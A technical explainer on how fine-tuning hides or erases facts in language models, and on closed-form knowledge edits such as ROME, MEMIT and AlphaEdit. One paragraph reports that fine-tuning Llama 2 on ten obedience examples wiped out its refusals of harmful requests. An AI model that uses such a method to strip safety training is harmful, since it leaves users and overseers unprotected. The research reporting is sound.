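When a model answers an old question wrongly, training may have erased the old fact, or the fact may still be in the weights while a newer answer scores higher. Psychologists also distinguish what a person has in memory from what they can retrieve at a given moment, as Tulving and Pearlstone did for memory of words in 1966. The difference matters because a developer may be able to recover a hidden fact with a better prompt or a little training, but has to teach an erased one again.

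There is some evidence that the old facts are hidden rather than erased. In the Qwen3 model that O'Neill and colleagues trained, facts the model no longer answered correctly kept much of their gain in log-probability. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may damage the recall of a fact without removing the fact. To test this, researchers have to recover the lost answers without giving them to the model.

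### Bringing lost answers back

The cleanest way to test whether an old fact is still stored is to try a new prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so any answer it brings back must already have been in them. Kotha and colleagues found in 2024 that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, as Palit, Draye and colleagues note in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026).

Further training can also bring answers back, but the experimenter has to make sure the training doesn't reteach them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

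The researchers took copies of the model from different points in this training and trained each for one epoch on half of the old questions. On the other half, copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training still scored 96%. Because the biographies are random, learning the answers in one half gives almost no help with the other, so the model must have kept the answers to the other half. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, a drop in performance on an old task that is reversed by further training on material containing none of the tested facts.

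The repair used half of the old questions, which is at least 150,000, since there were six about each of at least 50,000 people. Another of their experiments needed only ten examples, but it was about safety training. Llama 2 initially refused every harmful request in a test set. Training on ten examples that encouraged complete obedience reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and then training on ten refusals of other harmful requests raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that knowledge survived, because refusing is one general behaviour, which the ten refusals may have taught again.

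Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a task. The first 150 steps of training on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering training, while later steps changed them in quite different directions. This fits the idea that the first steps undid the earlier training. But the new questions had the same format as the old ones, so it isn't clear what the model lost.

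### A collapse that reverses without old data

Palit and colleagues found that old answers came back without any old data. They invented two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. They pretrained a small transformer on both groups until it recalled every fact, then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

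Recall of group A's facts went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** Recall fell to 12% within about 50 steps, when the model had learned about 40% of the new facts.
- **Recovery.** It then partly returned as training continued on the same new facts.
- **Erosion.** Finally it declined slowly, and was down to 29% after 1,200 steps.

Recall of group B's facts stayed mostly intact. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups' facts declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing.

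The model was never trained on group A again, so the answers it recovered must have survived the collapse. To explain how, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that goes through the same phases.

### The minimal model

The minimal model is an associative memory with two weight matrices. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a vector of length one that all facts share and eᵢ is a random vector of length one that belongs to fact i alone. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, questions about the same attribute have similar wording, which would give their keys a shared part.

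The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. Normalization then rescales h to the fixed length √d, where d is its dimension. The second matrix, the readout W₂, computes a softmax score for each possible answer. The 32 possible answers are split into two halves of 16. Group A, group B and the set of new facts each contain 128 facts, with d = 128 and α = 0.5. As in the transformer, the new answers all come from group B's half.

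Recall of group A fell to 17%, recovered to about 56%, and then eroded. The researchers changed one ingredient at a time to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the minimal model | Recall of group A during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse, partial recovery, erosion |
| Smaller α | Slower collapse, then only gradual forgetting as α approaches zero |
| New answers from both halves | Only gradual forgetting |
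| No normalization, or a function that sets negative numbers to zero in its place | Collapse without recovery |

Shared keys and concentrated answers therefore cause the collapse, and normalization makes the recovery possible.

### Why all the old hidden states move together

Let δ be the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. This vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training pushes the hidden state the other way. For n new facts, one gradient step changes the first matrix by

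ΔW₁ = −(η/n) Σ δⱼkⱼᵀ, with the sum over all new facts j.

This is the delta rule again, with −δ in place of the residual. Multiplying by an old key gives the change in that fact's hidden state:

ΔW₁k_old = −(η/n) Σ (kⱼᵀk_old) δⱼ.

The overlap of a new key with an old one is α, from the shared part, plus terms that involve the random parts. With α = 0.5 and d = 128, the overlaps are about 0.5, give or take 0.08. The small differences vary in sign from one new fact to the next, so their effects largely cancel. If we replace every overlap with α, we get

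ΔW₁k_old ≈ −ηα δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average of the new facts' errors. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact we ask about, so all the old hidden states move by the same vector. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift. In their simulations, the approximation matched the real movement to within 16% until the end of the collapse.

The shift is harmful only if the average error points consistently towards certain answers. Pretraining covered both halves of the answers, so the model's first guesses about new facts are spread over both, but the correct answers all lie in one half. Every new fact's error therefore pushes probability towards that half, and this push remains after averaging. When the new answers come from both halves, the old hidden states still move together, and nearly as far, but the movement favours one half only about a tenth as much.

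The model learns this common part much faster than the individual facts, as in the linear calculation for the early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. Here a fact's own error reaches its hidden state with a weight of 1/n, or 1/128, while the average error reaches every hidden state with a weight of α, or 0.5.

### Why the shift hides answers without scrambling them

Ignoring normalization, if every hidden state moves by the same vector, the readout adds the same set of numbers to the answer scores for every old fact. Suppose the correct answer to a group A question scores 5, its best rival in the same half scores 2, and the best answer in the other half scores 1. If the shift raises only the other half's scores, each by 6, its best answer now scores 7 and the model gets the question wrong. But the correct answer still leads its own half by 3.

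Palit and colleagues found this pattern in both networks. At the lowest point of the collapse, the minimal model answered 17% of group A's questions correctly, but the correct answer still ranked first within its half for 93% of them. In the transformer, the figures were 12% and 86%. Group B's facts escape most of the collapse because the shift raises the scores of the answers in their half by about the same amount.

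Normalization makes the collapse deeper. Because it fixes the length of the hidden state, the part specific to each fact shrinks as the shared part grows. In the minimal model, the average cosine between two old hidden states rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the fact-specific parts shrank by about a third. The readout weights for group A's answers changed by only about 5%, because the model soon gave those answers almost no probability on the new facts, which left almost no gradient to change the weights.

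The researchers also tested directly whether the facts had survived by removing the part of the change in W₁ that acts on μ and leaving everything else as trained, including the readout. When recall of group A was at its lowest, this edit raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised it from 55% to 91%.

### How normalization withdraws the shift

Suppose for simplicity that every new fact's hidden state has a shared part, the common shift, of length s and an individual part of length σ at right angles to it. After normalization, the two parts have lengths √d s/√(s² + σ²) and √d σ/√(s² + σ²). As s grows, the shared part grows at the rate √d σ²/(s² + σ²)^(3/2), and the individual part shrinks at the rate √d sσ/(s² + σ²)^(3/2).

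Whether training makes s larger depends on how much each part helps with the new facts. Palit and colleagues measure this with a slightly different kind of margin, the score of the correct answer minus the average score of all answers, weighted by the model's probabilities. The shared margin, γ_sh, is what the shared direction contributes per unit of length, and the individual margin, γ_ind, is what a fact's own part contributes. Multiplying each rate by its margin gives the speed of the shift:

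ds/dt = α√d σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind)/(s² + σ²)^(3/2).

At first, γ_sh is positive because the shift moves predictions into the correct half. It soon drops to nearly zero because the shared direction doesn't distinguish between the answers within that half. γ_ind is negative because the individual parts of the new hidden states still strongly favor wrong answers. Shrinking these parts reduces the loss, so the shift keeps growing.

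Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_ind becomes positive. The shift then weakens the part of each hidden state that gives the right answer, so training reduces the shift for the new facts. All hidden states share the same component, so the old ones move back too, and group A's answers can score highest again. Without normalization, the individual parts don't shrink when the shared part grows, and the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that could reverse the shift. A version of the equation that doesn't assume equal lengths for all new facts predicted the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

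The recovery is incomplete, partly because both margins shrink to zero as the model becomes confident in the new answers. This removes the pull on the shift, even if some of the shift remains. The readout also becomes biased toward the new answers, which normalization doesn't reverse. Freezing the readout during fine-tuning raised recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

### Why erosion lasts

The approximation ignored small differences between overlaps, and these differences move each old fact's hidden state differently. Each new fact's error moves an old fact's hidden state in proportion to the overlap between the two facts' random parts. Unlike the common shift, this fact-specific movement has no term that pulls it back, so it accumulates for as long as the new facts still produce errors.

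The fact-specific changes also push old facts towards particular new answers. When the minimal model got a group A question wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact. During the collapse, its wrong answers tended to be the ones most common among the new facts. The first pattern fits interference by individual facts and the second fits blind guessing, so the same fine-tuning run can produce both at different times.

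Preventing the collapse doesn't necessarily preserve the old facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training step, the minimal model learned the new facts without any collapse. But after 5,000 steps it recalled only 45% of group A's facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training. This may be because the model had to learn the new facts entirely through fact-specific changes, which cause erosion.

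### Subtracting the shift in the transformer

The transformer is closer to a real language model, so the researchers checked whether a common shift causes its collapse as well. For each old fact in group A, they recorded how much each answer's score had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged these changes over all the facts about the same attribute and subtracted the average from each fact's scores.

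This removed the collapse. The model recalled group A's facts almost perfectly at the point where it had previously recalled 12% of them, and only a slow decline remained. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse, followed by a recovery. The common shift removes most of an old fact's margin, and the fact-specific changes push many of the weakened facts' margins below zero.

This transformer had only attention layers. The researchers repeated the experiment with feed-forward layers and saw the same three phases, with recall falling to 53%, recovering to 93% and then gradually falling to about 75%. At the first low point, subtracting the average change raised recall from 53% to 99%.

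The shift came mostly from the weights that determine what the network writes. In the attention-only model, restoring the attention weights that transform copied information removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the weights that control where attention goes removed 11%. In the model with feed-forward layers, those layers and the attention weights that transform copied information each accounted for about half. This agrees with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues saw.

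According to the equation, the recovery should begin once the model has learned the new facts well enough, however many steps that takes. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, the bottom of the collapse moved from step 34 to step 100, but the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point each time. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, it had learned 89%, so the turning point doesn't come at a fixed accuracy. Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper, which the theory doesn't predict, because in it the learning rate affects only the speed of training.

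The subtraction helps locate the damage, but it isn't a practical repair because it requires the old questions and the model's original scores. The transformer also met the condition about concentrated answers only because the researchers designed the data to meet it. Synthetic biographies normally draw old and new answers from the same lists, as Zheng and colleagues' did. When Palit and colleagues drew new answers from both halves, there was no sudden collapse. Their suggestion that a shift towards new answers may be one form of lost task alignment therefore doesn't fully explain the collapse in ordinary biographies. However, the experiments on those biographies also trained on many more new people.

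### Removing one direction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues ran a harder test on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on real text. Their old facts were 422 facts from the CounterFact dataset, such as who makes a product or where an organisation has its headquarters. The model recalled 87% of them on their strict measure. They then fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new fact, without replaying any old ones. In both cases, no new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

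The first kind concerned invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, so a person's name doesn't help to predict the answers. The second kind concerned real products whose makers the model didn't know. Here the product does help to predict the maker, because a car model probably comes from a carmaker.

With both kinds, recall of old facts first rose to about 93%. The model had originally got 54 of the 422 questions wrong, but in 47 of these it already ranked the correct answer above all other possible answers, and only a continuation that wasn't an answer scored higher. Training on the new documents made the model favour answers over such continuations, and all the gains came from these 47 questions. This is a small example of fine-tuning on new facts revealing old ones.

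With 250 invented people, recall of the old facts then fell to 28% by step 80, when the model had learned only 3% of the new facts. It recovered as the model learned the new facts, but later eroded. With 1,000 people, recall fell further and stayed low for longer. With real products, it fell more slowly but never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact.

The equation for the shift gives a possible explanation. When γ_ind is positive, the shift settles at s = σγ_sh/γ_ind, where the two terms cancel. If answers are random, the shared direction stops helping once predictions are in the right region, so γ_sh is close to zero and the shift nearly disappears. If the type of product hints at its maker, the shared direction can keep helping, so γ_sh stays positive and the shift remains.

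In OLMo, the old questions had many different wordings, so the researchers couldn't average over old hidden states and changed the weights instead. In the minimal model, the updates for all the new facts add their shared error along μ, so the common shift is one outer product, and it dominates the weight change while the errors agree. Any matrix is a sum of outer products whose column vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are their row vectors, and the largest of these is the top singular component. The researchers therefore removed the top singular component of the weight change in each of OLMo's 112 attention and feed-forward matrices. As a control, they removed a random outer product of the same size.

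| New facts | Step | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: top component removed | Old facts: random component removed | New facts: as trained | New facts: top component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

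Removing the top component brought back most of the lost old facts, whichever kind of new fact the model had learned, although that component made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. With real products, much of the loss that looked permanent therefore came from a shift that training had never reversed.

The edit also removed part of what the model had learned about the new facts, so it might only have moved the model back to an earlier point in training. To check, the researchers compared edited and ordinary models with equal accuracy on the new facts. For real products, at 21% accuracy, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary model 81%. At 34% accuracy they recalled 88% and 73%, and at 66% accuracy, 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than rewind training, though the advantage is modest at some points.

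The random control's unchanged figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A random direction in a large matrix barely overlaps with any real input, so we would expect removing it to change almost nothing. Removing the second or third singular component would be a better test of whether the top one is special.

The recovery with invented people was also limited. At step 400, the model recalled 38% of the old facts, fewer than the 55% it recalled after training on real products, where there was no recovery. Most facts a developer would want to add have subjects that give some hint about the answer, so they may resemble the products more than the invented people. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model, with about a billion weights. They describe their minimal model as deliberately extreme and expect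 recovery to be weaker on real data, although the collapse may be more general.

### Do the new answers matter?

According to Palit and colleagues, the range of the new answers determines whether recall of old facts collapses or declines gradually. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found similar losses whether the new answers were real countries, invented countries or identifier-like labels.

The two groups agree about keys. If the keys share little, the minimal model shows no collapse, whatever the answers are. This matches the small losses that Kaplan and colleagues found with random identifiers.

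Their analyses also have a similar structure. Kaplan and colleagues divide the disturbance to an old fact into a bias and a fluctuation. The bias is a consistent push that fades as the model learns the new facts and stays limited however many there are. The fluctuation is the random-walk disturbance in their formula for forgetting, and it grows with the number of new facts. The bias roughly corresponds to the common shift, and the fluctuation to erosion. However, Kaplan and colleagues keep the bias small by assuming that each new fact has a different answer, while Palit and colleagues study a case where the new answers all push in the same direction and the bias is large.

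Timing may explain part of the difference. Kaplan and colleagues report the loss after the model had learned all the new facts, when a shift caused by random answers should have largely disappeared. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of new answers still affected recall late in Palit and colleagues' experiment. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of group A ended about 20 points lower when the new answers all came from the other half than when they came from both halves.

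The training data differed too. Kaplan and colleagues mixed known facts, which had real answers, into the training set, while Palit and colleagues used no old facts. When Kaplan and colleagues' model began to favour invented answers, the known facts would have produced errors in the opposite direction and reduced any common shift. But these facts may have been too few to have much effect among a million new ones. Repeating the three answer conditions without known facts, and measuring accuracy on old facts throughout training, would show whether the answers cause an early collapse that the final accuracy doesn't reveal.

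## How does a closed-form rank-one edit differ from a gradient step?

In the two-fact example, gradient descent on the new fact does not reach the matrix (1, −2), which stores both facts. A closed-form edit computes the weight change from a formula that accounts for the old keys. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known edit of this kind, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by adding one outer product to one matrix of a transformer.

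### Deriving the ROME update

The edited matrix W + ΔW must return the new value v for the new key k, so ΔW k must equal the residual r = v − Wk. Many weight changes satisfy this condition, and ROME uses the one that changes the old answers least. The answer to an old key kᵢ changes by ΔW kᵢ, so ROME minimises the sum of ‖ΔW kᵢ‖² over all old keys.

Each row of ΔW affects only one entry of every answer, so we can solve for the rows separately. Let w be one row, written as a column vector, and let ρ be the matching entry of r. The row must satisfy wᵀk = ρ, and its share of the damage is the sum of (wᵀkᵢ)², which equals wᵀCw, where

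C = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, with the sum over all old keys i.

C is the second-moment matrix of the old keys. For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the sum of the squared overlaps between u and the old keys, so it measures how strongly they lie along u.

At the minimum, the gradient of the damage, 2Cw, must be a multiple of the gradient of the condition, which is k. (This is the method of Lagrange multipliers.) Hence w = μC⁻¹k for some number μ, and the condition wᵀk = ρ gives μ = ρ/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Putting the rows back together gives

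ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Meng and colleagues minimise the error on the old values and assume that W already fits those values as well as any matrix can. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) minimises the change in the old outputs, as here, so it doesn't need that assumption. Both versions need C to have an inverse.

### What changes and what stays the same

Running gradient descent on one fact until it fits changes the weights by r kᵀ/(kᵀk). This change and the closed-form edit are each a single outer product with the residual r as the column vector. They differ only in the row vector, which is a multiple of k for gradient descent and of C⁻¹k for the closed-form edit. If C is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the old keys use every direction equally, the two changes are identical.

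The change in an old answer shows why the row vector matters:

- Gradient descent: r × (kᵀk_old)/(kᵀk)
- ROME: r × (kᵀC⁻¹k_old)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the old keys' total squared overlap with its eigenvector. *ManiEdit* (2026) shows that a closed-form update of this type divides the new key's component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. The edit therefore changes the weights mostly along directions that overlap with the new key but only slightly with the old keys.

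The formula doesn't let us choose the column vector in the same way. *Moir* (2026) proves that information about which outputs matter most can't affect the solution, because the condition ΔW k = r already fixes what the edit must write. C also doesn't depend on margins, so an old fact that is close to being overwritten gets no more protection than one with a large margin.

### The two-fact example again

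The old key is k₁ = (1, 0), the new key is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix is W = (1, 0), and the residual is −1.6. With only one old key, C = k₁k₁ᵀ has no inverse, so we add 0.01 I, a small multiple of the identity matrix, which treats every direction as if old keys used it slightly.

C then has the entries 1.01 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the new key's components by these entries gives C⁻¹k₂ = (0.594, 80), which points almost exactly at right angles to the old key. The denominator is 0.6 × 0.594 + 0.8 × 80 = 64.36, and the weight change is

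ΔW = −1.6 × (0.594, 80)/64.36 = (−0.015, −1.989).

The new matrix is (0.985, −1.989). It returns −1 for the new key and 0.985 for the old one. The size of the added term determines how closely the edit resembles gradient descent:

| Method | W | Old answer (wanted: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent to convergence | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 |
| ROME, C = k₁k₁ᵀ + I | (0.415, −1.561) | 0.415 |
| ROME, C = k₁k₁ᵀ + 0.1 I | (0.870, −1.903) | 0.870 |
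| ROME, C = k₁k₁ᵀ + 0.01 I | (0.985, −1.989) | 0.985 |
| Limit as the added term shrinks to zero | (1, −2) | 1 |

The new answer is −1 in every row. For two keys of length one with overlap c and an added term εI, the rank-one edit changes the old answer by r × cε/(1 − c² + ε), while gradient descent changes it by r × c.

Protecting the old fact takes a larger weight change than gradient descent makes, and the difference grows as the keys become more alike. At an overlap of 0.99, with the same two values, the edit must move the weights by about 14, compared with about 2 for gradient descent. Such a large change could badly damage any fact that C leaves out.

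The edit can also work less well than gradient descent on a rewording of the new question. If a rewording produces the key (0.7, 0.714), which is a little closer to the old one, the matrix from gradient descent returns −0.89. The edit's matrix, (0.985, −1.989), returns −0.73 because it separates the two facts more sharply.

### Many new facts at once

ROME can't simply add up separate edits for many new facts, because the edits would interfere with one another. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to store many facts together. It minimises the squared error on the old and new facts combined. Let the columns of K and V be the new keys and values, and let C₀ be the second-moment matrix of the old keys. Setting the gradient to zero gives

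(W + ΔW)(C₀ + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ,

where K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values. If W already fits the old facts as well as possible, then WC₀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves ΔW(C₀ + KKᵀ) = (V − WK)Kᵀ, and so

ΔW = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V − WK.

RKᵀ is the first gradient step on all the new facts under squared error, apart from the learning rate. The inverse matrix on the right rescales it by how heavily the old and new keys use each direction. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) describes such closed-form updates as preconditioned gradient steps, meaning gradient steps multiplied by a correcting matrix. *AnyEdit++* (2026) shows that the change is also a sum of rank-one updates, one for each new fact.

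Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require the new answers to be exact. For a single fact, its change equals the ROME change multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the example, q is 64.36, so MEMIT closes 98% of the residual and the new answer is −0.98. If we multiply C₀ by 100, to give the old facts more weight, q falls to 0.64 and the new answer reaches only −0.03. The old answer improves only slightly, from 0.985 to 0.994.

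In a real model, Meng and colleagues set C₀ to λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys, typically with λ = 15,000. Since C₀ is a sum over old keys, this assumes that the layer holds 15,000 typical old facts. When they raised λ in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the edited model kept more of its original behaviour but adopted fewer of the new facts. Their score combining these two effects peaked at a λ of about 10,000.

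*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) describes a third method, EMMET, which requires exact answers for many new facts while changing the old outputs as little as possible. The same derivation as for ROME gives ΔW = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. If C is the identity matrix, this becomes RK⁺, the projection that gradient descent reaches when trained to convergence on all the new facts.

### Writing only where old keys are absent

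MEMIT balances preserving old facts against storing new ones. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this trade-off by confining the edit to the null space of the old keys, which contains the directions orthogonal to all of them. It finds the eigenvectors of C₀, discards those along which the old keys have a component, and builds a matrix P that projects any vector onto the span of the rest. Since Pk_old = 0 for every old key in the sample, a weight change of the form ΔP leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged, whatever Δ is.

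Fang and colleagues can therefore drop the old facts from the objective. They minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where the columns of K_p are the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution is

ΔW = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹.

With one new fact and no earlier edits, this is r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + kᵀPk). In the example, P keeps only the second coordinate, so Pk₂ = (0, 0.8). The resulting matrix, (1, −0.78), preserves the old answer exactly but returns only −0.02 for the new key, because the second term stops the edit after 39% of the residual. This term matters less for longer keys. If both keys had a length of 10, the edit would close 98% of the residual.

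In practice, the protection isn't exact either. Fang and colleagues note that the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as part of the null space. Old keys still have small components along those directions, so a large edit can change their answers. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leakage in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and found that it grew as the edits continued and often exceeded MEMIT's, which the paper attributes to the approximate null space.

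### What an edit needs that fine-tuning doesn't

Fine-tuning needs only text containing the new fact, whereas the ROME formula requires a matrix C, a layer to change, a key and a target value.

The old keys are unknown because nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C for ROME using 100,000 keys from the chosen layer as the model processed Wikipedia articles. They used every token in those articles, not only the names of subjects. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that the key usually has four times as many entries as the model's hidden state, and that collecting the statistics for all of MEMIT's layers usually takes tens of hours.

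Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the hidden states. They then ran it again with random noise added to the representation of the subject's name, which made the correct answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored part of the saved computation, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, restoring middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

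The key vector is the input to that layer's second feed-forward matrix at the last token of the name. It varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over several random openings. Without these openings, the editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME has no formula for the target value. Meng and colleagues found it with at most 20 steps of gradient descent on the layer's output vector, leaving the weights fixed. They optimised the vector to make the model predict the new answer, while penalising changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a". *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tried the new answer's own output vector instead. This brought the answer into the ten most likely tokens, whereas the value from gradient descent made it the most likely token.

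These preparations can take longer than the edit itself. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, finding the target vectors took 6.5 hours and computing the weight changes took 0.9 hours, while fine-tuning took about 29 minutes. Meng and colleagues searched for the vectors one at a time, and they note that running the searches in parallel would save much of this time.

### One edit at a time in real models

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning on CounterFact, a dataset they created for this purpose. In each test, they change one fact in the model to a false one, such as moving the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. They then prompt the model about neighbours, which are other subjects with the original answer, here other organisations based in Ankara. The first two score columns give the share of prompts for which the model assigned the new answer a higher probability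 than the original one, and the last gives the share for which it still assigned the correct answer the higher probability.

| Model | Method | Edited fact | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
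| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME stored the new fact about as reliably as fine-tuning and damaged neighbouring facts far less. It also did better on rewordings of the fact, so these results don't show the weakness from the two-fact example.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from C, because fine-tuning differed from ROME in other ways too. Both changed a single feed-forward matrix, but Meng and colleagues fine-tuned layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, where fine-tuning worked best. Fine-tuning also used a different loss and more than one step, and its gradient added an outer product for every prompt token that affected the answer, not just the last token of the name. Running ROME with C replaced by the identity matrix would test C's contribution directly. *Through the Looking Glass* concludes, from a separate comparison with another editing method, that C is the part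 of ROME worth keeping.

### When the protection fails

No row vector can protect the old facts if their keys already use every direction the new key uses. Suppose the matrix (1, −2) stores both facts from the example, and a third fact has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the value 1. The matrix has only two weights, and the first two facts determine both. ROME changes the matrix to (1.72, −0.62), which returns 1.72 instead of 1 for the first key and 0.53 instead of −1 for the second, so the second fact is overwritten. The total squared damage is 2.86, the least that any exact edit can cause. Gradient descent causes only slightly more, 3.06.

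In general, the least possible damage is ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k), which is small when the new key has a large component in a direction that the old keys rarely use. A sample of 100,000 keys will normally span a space of a few thousand dimensions, so real edits rely on directions that are little used rather than unused.

AlphaEdit fails differently in this case because its projection shrinks the new key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the edit may then be too weak to store the new fact. Protecting more material makes this more likely. *MuEdit* (2026) shows that an edit that must preserve knowledge from several domains can use only the directions that are free in all of them.

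C can't separate facts about the same subject when the prompts begin with the subject's name, because the model computes ROME's key before it processes the rest of the prompt. Questions about a university's location and its founder then have the same key. Only the target value can preserve the other facts, which is why Meng and colleagues added the penalty to their search. The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

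The protection also fails when the sample misses an old key. If C contains no trace of k₁ and treats all directions equally, ROME reduces to gradient descent and the old answer falls from 1 to 0.04. The damage is greater if the sample contains only the key (0, 1), so that C = (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ + 0.01 I. The direction of the old key then appears unused, so the edit writes almost entirely along it. The matrix becomes (−1.62, −0.03), and the old answer changes from 1 to −1.62. *Moir* argues that choosing the sample text amounts to choosing what the edit protects. Wikipedia may therefore poorly represent the keys a model uses for program code or conversation.

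C can also become out of date. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, editing the second matrix of one feed-forward layer doesn't change that layer's own keys. But MEMIT spreads each new fact over several layers, six in GPT-J, and a change in one layer alters the keys in later ones. MEMIT recomputes the new facts' keys after editing each layer, but it estimates C₀ before editing begins.

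## Do closed-form edits forget less after many edits?

Most early tests of editing changed one fact in a fresh copy of the model. Keeping a model up to date requires sequential editing, where each edit starts from the weights that earlier edits left behind. In this setting, ROME and MEMIT at first lose fewer facts than fine-tuning on one fact at a time, but after enough edits the whole model can break down.

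### How researchers score an edited model

Most studies report four scores. Efficacy, or reliability, is the share of edited facts for which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, or locality, is the share of neighbouring facts that keep their old answers. General ability is performance on unrelated tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or answering exam questions.

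On CounterFact, the first three scores usually come from comparing the probabilities of the new and original answers. A model with no knowledge left would score about 50% by chance, so scores near 50% on all three suggest a broken model rather than one that remembers half its facts. Even with a high score, a model may not write the new answer, because a third answer could be more probable than both. *BetaEdit* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable of all.

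Whether an edit works also depends on the format of the prompt. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. When they turned a successfully edited question into a sentence to complete, the model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time. For example, ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer about Martha Neumark's date of birth to 1904, but the model still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

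### Gradual decline, then collapse

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using CounterFact facts about different subjects. At first, nearly every new ROME edit succeeded, but scores on neighbouring facts steadily fell and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sequence, the model suddenly collapsed. It forgot most earlier edits and failed at unrelated tasks, and new edits no longer succeeded reliably.

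MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. In GPT-J, the collapse came after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, and until then MEMIT had lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. This was a hard test for MEMIT, because Gupta and colleagues applied it to one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues had designed it to store many facts together.

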